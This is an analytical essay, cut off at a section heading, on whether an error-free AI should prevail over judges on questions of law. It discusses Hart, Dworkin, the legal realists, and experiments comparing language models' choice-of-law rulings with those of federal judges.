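# Should a more knowledgeable, error-free machine be trusted over human authorities on questions of law?

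## The argument for deferring to the machine, and its terms

Since the 1970s, legal scholars have argued about whether computers could do the work of judges, and whether they should. Much of that argument concerns machines that make mistakes. Suppose instead that a computer knows every legal source and errs less often than any judge, jurist or rabbi. Should its answers to legal questions prevail over theirs? Some people think so, because a person who wants to know what the law requires has good reason to ask whoever knows it best. Their opponents hold that the power to settle a legal question comes from a source such as an office, a constitution or the consent of those who must obey, not from being right. Here "the system" means such a computer, and an error-free system is the limiting case.

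Suppose a tenant ends her lease by email, under a statute that requires notice "in writing". Her landlord admits he read the email the day she sent it, but he claims another year's rent. A court rules that an email is not writing under the statute, and she has no further appeal. She puts the same facts to a system that nobody has ever caught in an error. Its answer is that the email was valid notice and she owes nothing. If that is correct, the court has ordered her to pay a debt that does not exist. It is not obvious what she should believe, whether she must pay, or what the bailiff should do.

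### Questions of law, and what one can do with an answer

The tenant and her landlord agree on the facts but disagree about what the law requires, so their dispute is over a question of law. If the landlord had denied receiving the email, the court would also have faced a question of fact, and knowing every statute would not have helped to answer it.

The line between law and fact is less clear in practice. In American jury trials, the jury finds the facts and the judge determines the law, but someone must also apply the law to the facts. Lawyers call this a mixed question, such as whether a driver took reasonable care or whether the police had probable cause for a search. *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (Newman, 2026) traces how the US Supreme Court has dealt with such questions on appeal. Under the Court's test since 2018, an appeal court decides the question afresh if answering it takes primarily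 legal work, but intervenes only for clear error if the work is primarily factual. In 1985 the Court conceded that the choice to label a question legal or factual is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis".

Newman, a federal appeals judge, thinks that applying a standard to facts is legal work however many facts there are, and the dictionary definition in Justia's *question of law* also includes application. The argument for the system depends on this wide sense, because a machine that could only recite the statute would be useless to the tenant, who wants to know whether her email satisfies it. But it also covers questions like negligence, where Newman suggests courts may not find it important or practical to set a more precise standard than "reasonable care under the circumstances". It is least clear for those questions that there is one answer to find.

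A judge can also consult the system's answer, defer to it or be bound by it. A judge who consults it weighs the answer alongside the arguments of counsel and makes up her own mind. The American judge Kevin Newsom proposed only this in 2024, when he suggested in an insurance case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, that chatbots might help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, compares that opinion to the defeat of Garry Kasparov by a chess computer. A judge who defers adopts the answer because it is the system's, even if the reasons for it leave her unconvinced. If the answer is binding, it alone determines what the bailiff must do, whatever the judge thinks.

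People can defer to the system without its answers being legally binding. A judge could defer to it in every case she hears, while only the judgment she signs has legal force. The tenant could fully accept the system's answer that she owes nothing and still pay because a court has ordered her to.

### Two kinds of authority

A doctor who diagnoses a broken wrist has expert authority, which comes from knowledge. Her diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe that his wrist is broken, but she cannot oblige him to wear a cast, and he loses that reason if a better X-ray shows no fracture. A football referee who awards a penalty has binding authority, the power to settle what others must do whether or not the decision is right. The players have to line up for the kick even if the defender is certain that the ball never touched his hand and the spectators with the best view agree with him.

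Philosophers usually distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a theoretical authority's judgment as a reason to adopt a belief and a practical authority's directive as a reason to act. Most theorists add that the reason to act does not depend on the content of the directive. If a legitimate legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers must obey it, just as they would have had to obey a limit of 50. The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further and holds that such a directive replaces the driver's own reasons about what speed is sensible rather than just adding to them, a thesis known as preemption.

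Judges usually have both kinds of authority, so the two are easy to confuse. The court that ruled against the tenant knows a good deal of law, which gives her some reason to believe its reading of the statute. It also has the power to order payment. A law professor who has studied that statute for thirty years may know it better than the court does, but he cannot cancel the debt. Legal systems have always had people outside the courts who know more than the judge on some point, and have let the judge decide anyway.

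### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the case for the system runs as follows.

1. Questions of law have correct answers.
2. The system finds those answers more often than human authorities do.
3. People can know that it does.
4. Whoever wants the correct answer should defer to the more reliable source.
5. A source to which people should defer should also have the power to decide.

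Therefore, where the system and a human authority disagree on a question of law, the system's answer should prevail.

Premises 1 to 4 concern only expert authority. If they are true, the tenant should believe that she owes nothing. Premise 5 is needed to justify having a bailiff enforce that answer, because it moves from a reason to believe an answer to a power to impose it. Premise 4 also applies only to people who want the correct answer, so it does not cover a litigant who instead wants a quick answer or one that her opponent will accept.

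The objection to premise 1 is that legal sources sometimes conflict or fail to settle a question. In those cases there is no correct answer, and the system's output is a choice that somebody built into it. The familiar objection to premise 2 is that machines make mistakes, but how often they do can be measured. Premise 3 is difficult to test because the usual way to check a legal answer is to ask good lawyers and judges, whom the system supposedly surpasses. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes that expert panels compare opinions without knowing which came from a computer. An opponent of premise 4 can accept the system's whole record and still doubt that a record is enough to make a judge drop a conclusion she has reasoned her way to.

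The objections that would apply even to a perfect machine are objections to premise 5. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that it matters whether the person judging could one day be in the defendant's position. Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), describes this as a reason to keep some judgment in human hands even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) grants that a computer might accurately predict what a good judge would decide, but objects that the prediction would rest on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The same question of who may decide arises in religious law, as in the dispute over Torah scrolls checked by computer.

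Some philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, consider the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as experts on what duties people have. If they are right, premise 5 needs little further argument, because a better expert on legal duties is a better authority, and the court's order gives the tenant no independent reason to comply. Most political philosophers reject this view, so a defender of the system who relies on it would have to defend it too, and that dispute is larger than the one over premise 5.

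### Where the question came from

The law professor Anthony D'Amato put the question in its modern form in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977). He used the computer to test whether the rule of law is possible as something distinct from the rule of persons. He assumed that the law has become completely determinable, so that existing law decides even the hardest case, and that replacing the judge with a computer reduces human discretion to zero. He then asked what society would gain and lose.

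D'Amato's machine was statistical. Researchers would read every reported case in a jurisdiction and enter the facts that mattered to the court, perhaps fifty per case, along with the court's name and the winning side. The computer would use multiple regression to compare the facts of a new case with those of the old ones and return a number between −1 and +1. The sign of the number decides the case, plus for the plaintiff and minus for the defendant, and a result near zero indicates a close case. A jury or similar body would still find the facts. For mixed questions of law and fact, such as whether a driver was negligent, D'Amato thought that society could either let the computer decide or let the jury decide and enter its answer.

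His sample outputs are hard to reconcile with his first assumption. One is 0.0037, which means the plaintiff wins even though the law hardly favours either side. A computer can always return a winner in such a case, but that does not mean the plaintiff had the better legal claim.

D'Amato answered with a qualified yes. He would start with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law (the rules on which state's law governs a dispute), where litigation costs a great deal and a mistake does limited harm. A higher court could re-examine every result between −0.05 and 0.05, and its decisions would go back into the program. Where public policy might override the precedents, a human judge would make the final decision. The drawbacks he saw included that the common law would freeze, since new decisions would only repeat old ones, and that quality might fall if computers moved on to the merits of cases.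 The benefits he weighed against these were cheaper and faster decisions, fewer lawsuits, and an impartiality that the public doubts judges have.

D'Amato's article, which opened the debate, assumes premise 1 and then weighs costs instead of making the five-step argument. He supposed that the ordinary person would prefer a cheap, prompt ruling on procedure to a correct one, though not when on trial for his life. If so, the condition in premise 4, that people want the correct answer, fails for the questions he proposed to hand over first.

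Two decades later, *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (Smith, 1998) argued that the question itself rests on two delusions. Smith was a Canadian law professor who had run a research project on artificial intelligence. The first delusion, "Descartes' Error", is the belief that intelligence can exist apart from a human body. Smith drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose brain-damaged patients could work out the best plan but could not act on it because they had lost the emotional part of their thinking. The second, "Leibnitz's Fallacy", is the belief that a mathematically precise language could express all human thought, so that people could settle disputes by calculating.

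The objection about bodies does little to weaken the five premises, because they require the system to find correct answers, and a machine might do that without understanding anything as a person does. Smith's supporting evidence is also out of date. He wrote that no computer managed natural language as well as a two-year-old, but Kieffaber reports that the lawyer Adam Unikowsky has since given a chatbot a term's worth of Supreme Court cases and found that many of its answers matched the Court's.

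His point about precision is more fundamental because it bears on premise 1. Terms like "malice" and "reasonable doubt", he argued, are useful to lawyers because they are imprecise, and making them exact would do more harm than good. A single set of facts may also fall under several doctrines. When a hospital wrongly posted notice that a nurse had an infectious disease, her lawyer could have pleaded negligence, breach of contract, defamation or invasion of privacy. Yet some of Smith's examples weaken his argument. He mentions fixed ages for voting and for criminal responsibility, which are crude measures of maturity but exact rules that any clerk can apply. A law can serve its purpose only roughly and still give one answer, so Smith's argument applies only to terms that leave the answer open.

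The question came up again as software improved. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagined the discovery that the head of the US Supreme Court was a machine, and asked whether it would matter. By 2019 Volokh was arguing that we should evaluate a judge by the opinions produced and ignore how they were produced. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, Kerr replied that in judging "the process is the point of the exercise".

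### Why assume a machine without errors

Kieffaber takes the assumption furthest. He imagines a new republic whose legislators write the laws and whose only judge is a language model, "Judge.AI". Citizens can ask it beforehand whether an act is legal, and it will give the same answer if they are later prosecuted. Kieffaber tells readers, "Don't fight the hypothetical, assume it works", and concludes that textualists, who hold that judges should apply only the words of a statute, must welcome the result because it is predictable. But a predictable machine need not be correct, since it could misread a statute the same way every time. Judge.AI's answers are binding because the republic's founders gave them the force of law, not because they are accurate, so the example doesn't support premise 5.

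The assumption is still useful. As long as a machine judge makes errors, its critics can object to those without saying whether anything else is wrong with it. If the system never errs, the court is mistaken whenever the two disagree. A tenant whom the court orders to pay rent, contrary to the system's answer, does not in fact owe it. Anyone who still thinks she must pay needs a reason that does not depend on the court being right.

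Assuming that a system is free from error does not establish that anyone can know it is. The tenant's system has only a clean record, which may mean that it makes no mistakes or that nobody was able to spot them. The assumption also does not establish premise 1, because an answer can be free from error only if there is a correct answer for it to match. D'Amato needed a correct answer for every case and had to assume there was one.

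## Whether questions of law have correct answers

D'Amato could assume that existing law decides every case because he was running a thought experiment. Legal philosophers mostly agree that the law clearly decides a great many cases, but they disagree about the rest. How much the system could improve on judges depends on how many cases that leaves.

### Vehicles in the park

Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made this example famous and developed it in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers cars and buses, which belong to its core. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, which share some features with the plain cases and lack others. These doubtful cases belong to the rule's fringe, or penumbra. Hart called this uncertainty at the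 edges of rules open texture. At the fringe, he argued, whoever applies the rule has to make a "choice between open alternatives". The choice can be reasonable, but the rule does not determine it. Rules of interpretation don't remove the problem, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

Courts face such questions. In 1931, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from this case.

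Hart traced the fringe to the limits of the people who write rules. They cannot foresee every case, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The legislators who wrote the park rule decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but they never considered whether it also matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car. A system that had read every document they left behind would therefore find no decision on that point. It would have been more useful during drafting, when it could have listed every case that could arise. The legislators would still have had to settle each one themselves, but Hart accepted that judges could then apply the rule mechanically.

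On Hart's view, an error-free system gives the right answer in the core and indicates that the law is open at the fringe. It would be an error to tell a park keeper either that the rule forbids toy cars or that it allows them. A letter on paper is plainly "in writing", but if the legislature passed the statute before anyone used email, the tenant's emailed notice may fall at the fringe. If so, the court made no mistake in ruling against her, and the machine's answer that she owed nothing was wrong because the law had not yet settled the matter.

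Some rules have a wider fringe of unclear cases than others. A rule about which side of the road to drive on has almost none. At the other extreme are standards such as reasonable care or a "fair rate" for an industry to charge. An extortionate rate is clearly unfair, but in less extreme, realistic cases Hart saw no "uniquely correct answer", only reasonable compromises between interests.

A legal system can also deliberately narrow the fringe of unclear cases. It could declare that anything with wheels and a motor is a vehicle. Every question about toy cars would then have an answer, but the rule would settle them "in the dark", as Hart put it, before anyone had seen what was at stake. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that this was his main point. On that reading, he was recommending that courts apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion, and his case did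 not rest on the nature of language. If so, a society that cared enough about certainty could make premise 1 true of more questions by adopting cruder rules, though some of the correct answers would be unreasonable.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the core as well. He asked about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. That is a good objection to a machine that only matches words to definitions. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because a purpose can also produce a clear answer, and a system could take purposes into account. The toy car is a harder case because two aims compete, and knowing both does not show which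 should take priority.

Hart's view has the uncomfortable consequence that people in these cases can be punished under rules that did not exist when they acted. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* gives the example of a man fined for taking a rickshaw into the park. If rickshaws become vehicles only when the judge says so, he had no rule to break when he set out. A system that everyone could consult beforehand would spare him the surprise by announcing a rule early, as Kieffaber's Judge.AI does. Early notice is valuable, but it does not show that the rule already existed.

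### Dworkin and the perfect judge

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that the law settles more cases than Hart thought. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and when Tom later sues to enforce it, Tim argues that it is invalid. The community is divided on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and so are the legislators, few of whom thought about the question when they voted. Dworkin held that the question may still have a right answer. Lawyers treat every contract as either valid or not valid. If it is valid, the judge has a duty to enforce it, and if not, a duty to refuse. Disagreement about which of these is true does not show that neither is, just as historians can be unsure whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower even though he either did or didn't.

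One objection is that there is a third possibility, just as a man who is neither young nor old may be middle-aged. Dworkin agreed that a legal system could class contracts made by teenagers as "inchoate" and let judges enforce them or not as they thought best. But he saw no sign in the way lawyers talk that existing law has such a category.

A better reply is that neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true of Tom's contract because no lawmaker has settled the matter. Dworkin explained how this could be so with a game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, a statement about David is true only if Dickens wrote it or committed himself to it, and false only if he denied it or committed himself to denying it, so "David had type-A blood" is neither true nor false. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it fits better than its denial with what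 Dickens wrote, for instance because it better explains why David behaved as he did. Nearly every interesting question about David then has an answer, even though the text is the same.

Dworkin conceded that Tom's question has no right answer if law works like the strict game, but it almost certainly has one if law works like the looser game. He thought that which game law resembles is a question of fact about how a country's lawyers argue, so Premise 1 could be true in one legal system and false in another. How lawyers talk is weak evidence, though. Hart observed that English courts often claim to be searching for existing law when they are in fact making it.

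The logical part of Dworkin's case also proves less than he wanted. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) concludes that his proof only moves Hart's penumbra further back. Suppose that every contract is valid unless the legislature has made it invalid. Tom's Sunday contract is then valid if the legislature was silent about Sundays, but someone still has to decide whether it was silent about them when it used the word "sacrilegious".

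Dworkin invented a judge called Hercules to show what finding the right answer would involve. *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?* (Fortson) quotes his description of Hercules as "a lawyer of superhuman skill, learning, patience and acumen". Hercules resembles the machine in this argument, but he needs more than legal learning. *Natural Law Revisited* (Dworkin, 1982) compares judges to novelists who write a book in turn, each adding a chapter. A novelist who inherits the opening of *A Christmas Carol* must decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or corrupted by society. Her reading has to fit the existing chapters, and if both readings fit, she picks the one that makes the better novel.

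A judge's reading of the law must pass the same two tests, with political morality in place of literary merit. If courts have ruled for the makers of defective products in a long, unbroken line of cases, a judge who believes in consumers' rights cannot claim to find those rights in the cases, because that reading doesn't fit. Sometimes more than one reading fits the cases. Dworkin described two judges deciding the case of a pedestrian hit by a speeding driver on a road where most drivers speed. One thinks pedestrians should look out for themselves, and the other thinks they may expect drivers to obey the law. Both judges can know every precedent and still reach opposite results, because they disagree about what people owe each other.

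An all-knowing system would help greatly with fit. Dworkin admitted that real judges can justify only the part of the law that seems relevant to their case, whereas Hercules considers all of it. A machine could check a proposed principle against every decision on record and count how many it would have to treat as mistakes. That would not settle the pedestrian's case, because to be error-free in Dworkin's sense the machine must also be right about political morality. Guest (2016), who defends Dworkin in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, agrees that the theory depends on there being right answers to most evaluative questions. So a supporter of the system can rely on Dworkin for premise 1, but premise 2 then becomes the claim that a machine is a better moral judge than people are, which knowing more law does not show.

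Dorf on Law's *Is the Right Answers Thesis Superfluous?* (2010) tentatively calls Dworkin's thesis a distraction because it answers a practical question about how law functions with a metaphysical claim. This complaint has more force against premise 3 than against premise 1, which it doesn't refute because premise 1 is itself a claim about whether answers exist. If competent lawyers cannot agree on the right answer even when they know all the facts, it is hard to see how they could check that the system had found it.

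### The realists' doubt

Hart and Dworkin both thought that legal rules decide most cases. The American legal realists of the 1930s were less sure. On the strongest version of their view, talk of rules is a myth, and law consists only of what courts decide and predictions of what they will decide. An error-free system would then have to predict every ruling, and to do that it might need to know less about statutes and more about each judge's habits and temperament.

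On this view, the law is whatever the court decides, so the machine can never be right when the court disagrees with it, and the argument for trusting it over the court fails. Its answer that the tenant's email was valid notice was just a wrong prediction of the court's ruling. A judge could not usefully consult it either, because it would only predict her own decision.

Hart thought the strong form was incoherent. A court exists only because rules give certain people the power to decide, and without those rules nothing would distinguish its rulings from anyone else's opinion. A rule with open-ended exceptions is also still a rule. If someone breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to help a person who is dangerously ill, the rule about keeping promises still exists.

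A milder doubt is that rules exist but judges decide by hunch and then look for a rule to cite. Hart accepted that some decisions may be made this way, but he compared most decisions to the moves of a chess player, who seldom recites the rules to himself but can cite them if challenged. Experiments with judges can test how often he is right. If the doubt is well founded, it strengthens the case for the machine, because there would be correct answers that judges regularly miss.

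Some of the realists' doubts came from the cases they studied. People rarely go to court over a question with an obvious answer, so the law reports contain a disproportionate share of doubtful ones. The realist Karl Llewellyn recognized this, and Schauer quotes his remark that litigated cases stand to the mass of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". An estimate of how many legal questions have correct answers therefore depends on whether one counts all the questions people ask or only those that reach a court.

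### Deciding a case and making a rule

In 1951 the English Court of Appeal held that, without a contract, someone who carelessly gives false information owes no duty of care to a person who loses money by relying on it. In 1963 the House of Lords held that such a duty can exist. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, uses the two rulings to show how an easy question can become a hard one. A system trained on every English decision up to 1955 would have correctly answered "no duty". By the time the Lords heard their case, that answer was open to serious argument.

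A court that decides a case like this also makes a rule for later cases. The new rule has to be reconcilable with earlier decisions, but usually other possible rules are too. It may rest on a distinction that no earlier court considered, or reflect a change in values since those decisions. A system trained on past decisions learns what they have in common, which may not include the rule a court should adopt next. More fundamentally, there may be no correct answer for the system to discover before the court rules. Whether the ruling is good depends on the reasons for it and on whether later courts accept it.

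The objection doesn't apply to core cases. A court that orders a tenant to pay rent she has already paid is getting the law wrong, not making a new rule. Dworkin would also reject the objection for many bold decisions. He cited the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who found the principle underlying the modern law of negligence in a variety of older cases. Dworkin saw this as an interpretation of existing law, however new it looked.

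Defenders of the system can reply that it need not rely only on patterns in old cases. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick held that judges in hard cases use three kinds of argument, which Lucy sets out. They ask whether a proposed ruling is consistent with binding rules, whether it coheres with the wider principles of the legal system, and whether its consequences are acceptable. A machine might do all this better than a judge. It could find a conflict with an obscure statute that counsel had missed. It could also forecast what would happen if everyone followed the ruling, though MacCormick was more interested in what conduct the ruling would permit or forbid.

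Judges assess consequences by justice, common sense, public policy and convenience, and MacCormick saw no reason to think that these reduce to a single scale. Two judges can agree on what a ruling's consequences will be and still weigh them differently. A machine must also weigh them, and if its designers choose the weights, its answer applies their priorities, however good its forecasts are.

Theories of law disagree about whether the knowledge needed for this kind of weighing is knowledge of law. For Hart, it is the knowledge a good legislator needs, and a judge uses it because she is doing a legislator's work when a case falls at the fringe of a rule. For Dworkin, weighing principles is part of finding the law, but he holds that judges should not decide cases by what advances the community's collective goals. On his view, a machine that picked the ruling with the best overall effects would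 be answering a different question from the one the litigants asked.

Some writers expect the open questions to disappear, and Lucy quotes a prediction that more data and better inference will "make legal uncertainty obsolete". Uncertainty could vanish if everyone followed the system's answers, because people would always know their legal position. But this would not show that the answers were correct, since people would have the same certainty if everyone agreed to settle the open questions by coin toss and the results were published.

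### A thousand questions

How much more accurate the system can be than judges depends on how many questions are open. Suppose people bring 1,000 questions of law, of which 700 have one correct answer and 300 are open, with two permissible answers each. If judges get 90% of the 700 right, they answer 630 correctly, while the system answers all 700 correctly, a gain of 70. On the other 300, neither can be more accurate, because both answers are permissible.

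The argument for the system concerns cases where it disagrees with a human authority, and open questions have a larger effect on those cases. Suppose that the system always gives one answer, and that on open questions the judges choose each permissible answer half the time, independently of the system. They will then disagree on about 150 of the 300 open questions, and on the 70 questions that the judges got wrong. The judges are mistaken in fewer than a third of these 220 disagreements. The table repeats the calculation for other splits, with the judges' accuracy held at 90%.

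| Determinate questions | Open questions | Judges' errors the system corrects | Disagreements on open questions | Share of disagreements where the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 99 | 5 | 95% |
| 900 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 700 | 300 | 70 | 150 | 32% |
| 300 | 700 | 30 | 350 | 8% |

The top row is close to Dworkin's view that questions without a right answer are extremely rare in a mature legal system. Hart's view suggests a lower row, particularly for appeals, where hard cases are more common. The gain is not always smaller in lower rows, because it equals the number of determinate questions multiplied by the judges' error rate, and the determinate questions that people litigate may be difficult. If 300 questions are determinate and judges get only 70% of them right, the system corrects 90 errors, more than in the original example.

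Dworkin's row also holds only if the system is as good at political morality as at law. Suppose legal sources alone settle 700 of his 990 determinate questions, and the other 290 depend on a moral judgment like the one about the pedestrian. If the system is perfect on the 700 and no better than the judges on the 290, its gain falls back to 70.

Letting the system prevail in all 220 disagreements would correct 70 errors and replace 150 permissible answers with other permissible answers, without reducing accuracy. But in those 150 cases the system's choice would determine which party wins, and its accuracy cannot justify that choice. Asked an open question, an error-free system would report that the law permits two answers and leave someone else to choose between them.

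To do that, it would first have to tell open questions from determinate ones, which is where Hart and Dworkin disagree. Anyone who tests such a system also has to take a side. An answer key with one correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions would mark judges wrong on about 150 open questions where they had made no mistake.

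## How accurately AI systems and judges answer questions of law

The thought experiment assumes premise 2, that the system finds correct answers more often than human authorities do. Researchers can test whether any existing machine does so. Most recent tests use large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn to write from huge amounts of text. The most direct comparisons give a model the same case that real judges decided in an earlier experiment.

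### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 US federal judges decide an appeal from an international tribunal, using a real case with small changes. Each judge had 55 minutes and briefs that focused on one easily understood issue of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic.

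The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, the model received the facts, the legal materials and summaries of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in this experiment, and the judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like a judge by rewording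 their instructions, but failed. They call the model a formalist, meaning it decides by legal rules alone.

Posner and Saran describe this as following the law more accurately than the judges did, but their experiment measured what influenced the decisions, not whether they were correct. A judge may have good grounds for giving a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o could even be mistaken in giving it so much. GPT-4o's decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, which is better evidence of accuracy because the defendant's personality had no bearing on the legal issue.

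### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a question with a clearer answer. It concerned choice of law, one of the first areas D'Amato wanted to hand to computers.

The human results came from an experiment reported in *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a realistic car accident case. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The lawsuit took place in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

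A Wyoming court applies the law of the state where the accident happened, a firm rule that leaves very little to judgment. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a looser standard. Klerman and Spamann assumed that this standard requires the law of the state where both parties live.

By that measure, the judges followed the law in 52% of cases and GPT-5 followed it in all of them. Sympathy had no measurable effect on either, though it had affected judges in the war-crimes appeal. Computertrends gives scores for six other models.

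| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Judges can score near 50% without guessing, because Wyoming and South Dakota require opposite answers for any given accident. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Any group of judges who ignore which state's court they are sitting in will, on average, get half their answers right, whatever their reasons. The judges' score of 52% therefore means that the governing law made little difference to their decisions. Klerman and Spamann report "at best weak evidence that the law matters".

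It is less clear what did influence the judges. Spamann and Klerman noticed that judges who had to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. In an earlier version of the study, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages.

Whether these judges made mistakes depends on which answers count as correct. For South Dakota, that rests on Klerman and Spamann's own assumption about what the standard requires. A judge who thinks the place of the accident has the most significant relationship to the case may be using discretion that the standard gives her. Posner and Saran accept this. Computertrends reports that they stress that judges' apparent inconsistency under a standard may reflect a deliberate effort to avoid rulings that seem morally or socially wrong. Some of the South Dakota cases may therefore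 be open questions.

A less flattering explanation is that judges favor plaintiffs. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found some evidence of this in state and federal courts. A judge who chooses a state's law because the victim would receive more money under it is not deciding by which state has the most significant relationship to the case.

Wyoming is the clearer test because its rule is mechanical. According to the French-language report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, every federal judge followed the law in two of the four Wyoming versions, but some erred in the other two. GPT-5, a 2025 model, made no errors, and its lead over the judges was statistically significant in each state separately.

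The original experiment was public before GPT-5 appeared, so the model may have learned from discussions of it. That is unlikely to fully explain GPT-5's better results, because GPT-4.1 and the two Llama models also came out after the experiment and did much worse. The judges also worked from prepared materials, so the experiment measures how well someone applies the law to a file and shows little about how well they would find the relevant law themselves.

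### Posner's own reservations

Posner does not think these results justify replacing judges. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a strict rule that would lead to a bad decision.

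How far this undermines premise 2 depends on whether the law permits such departures. If the law does permit them, the rigid answer is sometimes legally wrong, and the models' scores overstate their accuracy. If it does not, a judge who departs from the rule puts justice ahead of the law. She may be right to do so, but her answer to the question of law is still less accurate. Premise 2 would then stand, and the objection would apply instead to premise 5, which gives the more accurate source the power to decide.

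One of the three obstacles Posner also named to replacing judges with AI is that models cannot reliably explain their decisions, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Judges had a similar problem in the war-crimes experiment, where the defendant's character had a large effect on their decisions but they left it out of their written reasons.

Another obstacle is that courts work within hierarchies, deal with other jurisdictions, and respond to political and social pressure. A machine would struggle to take over that role, but it could still answer legal questions better than a court.

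The third obstacle is what Posner calls the "paradox of the official story". Models learn from judicial opinions, which present decisions as the product of legal reasoning and leave out much of what influenced the judge. This omission makes it harder for a machine to predict or imitate judges, but it may help a machine say what the law requires, unless the strongest version of legal realism is correct.

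Posner expects judges to use AI more and more, without always admitting it. But in a close case, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". If the law doesn't settle such a case, greater accuracy is no reason to prefer the machine's decision.

### When judges disagree with each other

Another argument for premise 2 starts from how much judges differ. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation between people's judgments of the same case. They distinguish it from bias, an average tendency to err in one direction. For numerical judgments, the two add up in a simple way:

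mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tenant is owed $1,000. One judge would award her $900 and another would award $1,300. The average award is $1,100, so the bias is $100. Each award is $200 from that average, so the noise is $200. The squared errors are 10,000 and 90,000, and their mean is 50,000, which equals 100² + 200². If both judges awarded $1,100 instead, the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would fall to 10,000, though the bias would still be $100.

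A program that always gives the same answer to the same facts has no noise, which is a large part of its appeal, but consistency alone does not make it more accurate. If a program awarded every such tenant $1,300, its mean squared error would be 90,000, worse than that of the two judges who disagree.

Many questions of law call for a yes or no answer. If such a question has only one correct answer and two judges disagree, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. So if randomly drawn pairs of judges disagree on 30% of these questions, judges get at least 15% of them wrong on average.

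The same reasoning applies to the war-crimes appeal. If 45 percent means percentage points, and if the defendant's character could not affect the correct ruling, then the judges were wrong at least 22.5% of the time, whether the law required them to affirm or reverse. That estimate is rough because there were only 32 judges. It also assumes that the appeal had a correct answer. If the law left the choice to the judges, the experiment shows that sympathy influenced that choice, which may be unfair but is not a legal error.

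Random error alone cannot explain the choice-of-law result. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law. If the eight groups were the same size, judges in the other six versions followed it only about 36% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. This suggests that many of those judges leaned the same way, either from bias or because they shared a view of the law that the answer key did not allow for.

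Other influences on judges matter less for premise 2. Wills cites research in which the order of evidence affected how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases. But people weigh evidence mostly to settle questions of fact, which the argument for the system doesn't cover.

### An examination and a classroom

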